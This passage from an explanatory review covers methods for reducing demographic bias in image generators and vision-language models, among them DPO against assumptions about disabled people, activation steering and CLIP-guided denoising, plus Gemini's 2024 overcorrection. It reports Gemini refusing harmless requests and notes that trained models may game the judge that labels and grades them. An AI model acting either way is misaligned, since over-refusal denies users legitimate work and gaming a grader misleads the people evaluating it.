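Balancing gender did not improve racial balance, which was not part of the target. The quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and the images matched their prompts slightly less well. Another quality measure, the Inception Score, rose from 1.87 to 2.10, but it also increases with variety, so more diverse images alone could explain the rise. The classifier that measured bias came from earlier research and did not supply the training labels.

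Liu and colleagues also trained VILA-U to name the demographic group in the same pictures, to test whether learning to recognise groups would reduce its bias. The gender bias in the images it generated fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Another unified model, Janus, often declined to assign a gender to an occupation in text, yet its generated images had a gender bias of 0.87. Aligning a model's text answers therefore does not replace aligning the images it generates.

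### Training against assumptions about disabled people

DPO can also target the way a model describes people. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 vision-language models to describe people in the PAIRS images. They then repeated the request with the words "considering they may have" one of nine types of disability. Many models began to guess at things the pictures did not show. For example, a calm person at a desk was described as withdrawn and tense once the prompt mentioned mental health.

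A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each pair of descriptions and checked them for unsupported guesses, stereotypes such as calling someone "brave" merely for being disabled, and language that pitied people or reduced them to their disability. The next table shows how often it found each problem in two small models, before and after the researchers added an instruction to be factual and avoid assumptions.

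| Model | Unsupported guesses | Stereotypes | Pity or reduction to disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 25.3% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% | 0.2% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.8% → 4.8% | 1.3% → 0% | 2.2% → 0% |

For DPO, the researchers used 1,045 COCO photographs that each showed one person. Whenever the judge found a problem in the description that took disability into account, they used that description as the rejected response and the neutral description as the preferred one. Panda and colleagues report that DPO reduced unsupported guesses more than the instruction did and eliminated the other two problems. Eliminating those two is a small achievement, because they were rare and the instruction had already removed them.

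The same judge model supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned to avoid wording that this judge flags. Its labels for unsupported guesses matched those of human annotators 90% of the time, but that check covered only 120 responses, all about vision impairment. The instruction looked less effective on a separate automatic measure of respectful language, where descriptions that mentioned disability still scored at least 5% worse than neutral ones in 56.5% of cases for InternVL3-2B and 46.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

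Since the preferred description in the training pairs never mentions disability, a model could also do well on them by ignoring that part of the request. This is usually right when the picture shows no sign of a disability, but it would be unhelpful if a user asked for a description of someone's wheelchair. Testing for this problem would require pictures in which the disability is visible and relevant.

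### Correcting a model while it runs

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its internal activity during use. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, developed one for cases such as a blind user asking which of two people is the doctor. If **h** is the activity in one part of the network, the method replaces it with

$$\hat{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h+\lambda(\mathbf a\odot\mathbf h+\mathbf b)$$

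The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. Reinforcement learning finds the values of **a** and **b**, with rewards set by a fixed rule instead of human preferences. Suppose the model chooses the man as the doctor 80% of the time. Each choice of the man then gets a reward of −1 and each choice of the woman gets +1, until the two are equally common. A penalty keeps most entries of **a** and **b** at zero, and a limit on the KL divergence keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

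The correction changes less than 0.005% of the model's parameters, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues report only a small loss of capability. Users can also weaken the correction by lowering λ from 1 towards 0, which retraining does not allow.

The method balances each occupation separately, which avoids the problem with surgeons and nurses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that earlier steering methods often reduced the overall preference for stereotyped answers but worsened the imbalance within occupations.

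Equal rates are still a limited goal. A model that chose between the two people by tossing a coin would meet it perfectly, but the blind user would be better off being told that the picture does not show who the doctor is. The reward also measures the same quantity as the main bias score, so a good score provides little information about other kinds of bias.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) assigns a target group to each picture an image generator makes. For gender, the method makes a quick preview from each piece of starting noise, uses CLIP to rank the previews by how male or female they look, and assigns "male" to half and "female" to the other half. As the generator removes the noise, the method adjusts each picture until CLIP matches it to its target. The only racial targets are Asian, Black and white, so the method cannot balance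 other racial groups. Because CLIP guides the changes, an audit would need labels from people or an unrelated classifier.

### Overcorrection in Gemini

Google's Gemini is a well-known example of a bias correction applied to the wrong prompts. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users shared historically inaccurate pictures, including people of colour as German soldiers in the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

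The explanation did not identify preference alignment as the cause, but any correction that ignores the prompt can fail in the same way. An audit should therefore include prompts that specify a group or historical setting, where the correction should change nothing, as well as prompts that specify neither.

Google began to restore images of people in August 2024, at first for paying users. In Balestri's audit of later models, Google's Nano Banana showed mostly women for prompts such as "a person", while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed mostly men. Nearly everyone in both sets of images appeared white. It is unclear from the images alone whether the companies have stopped trying to balance the people shown for such prompts or are trying and failing.
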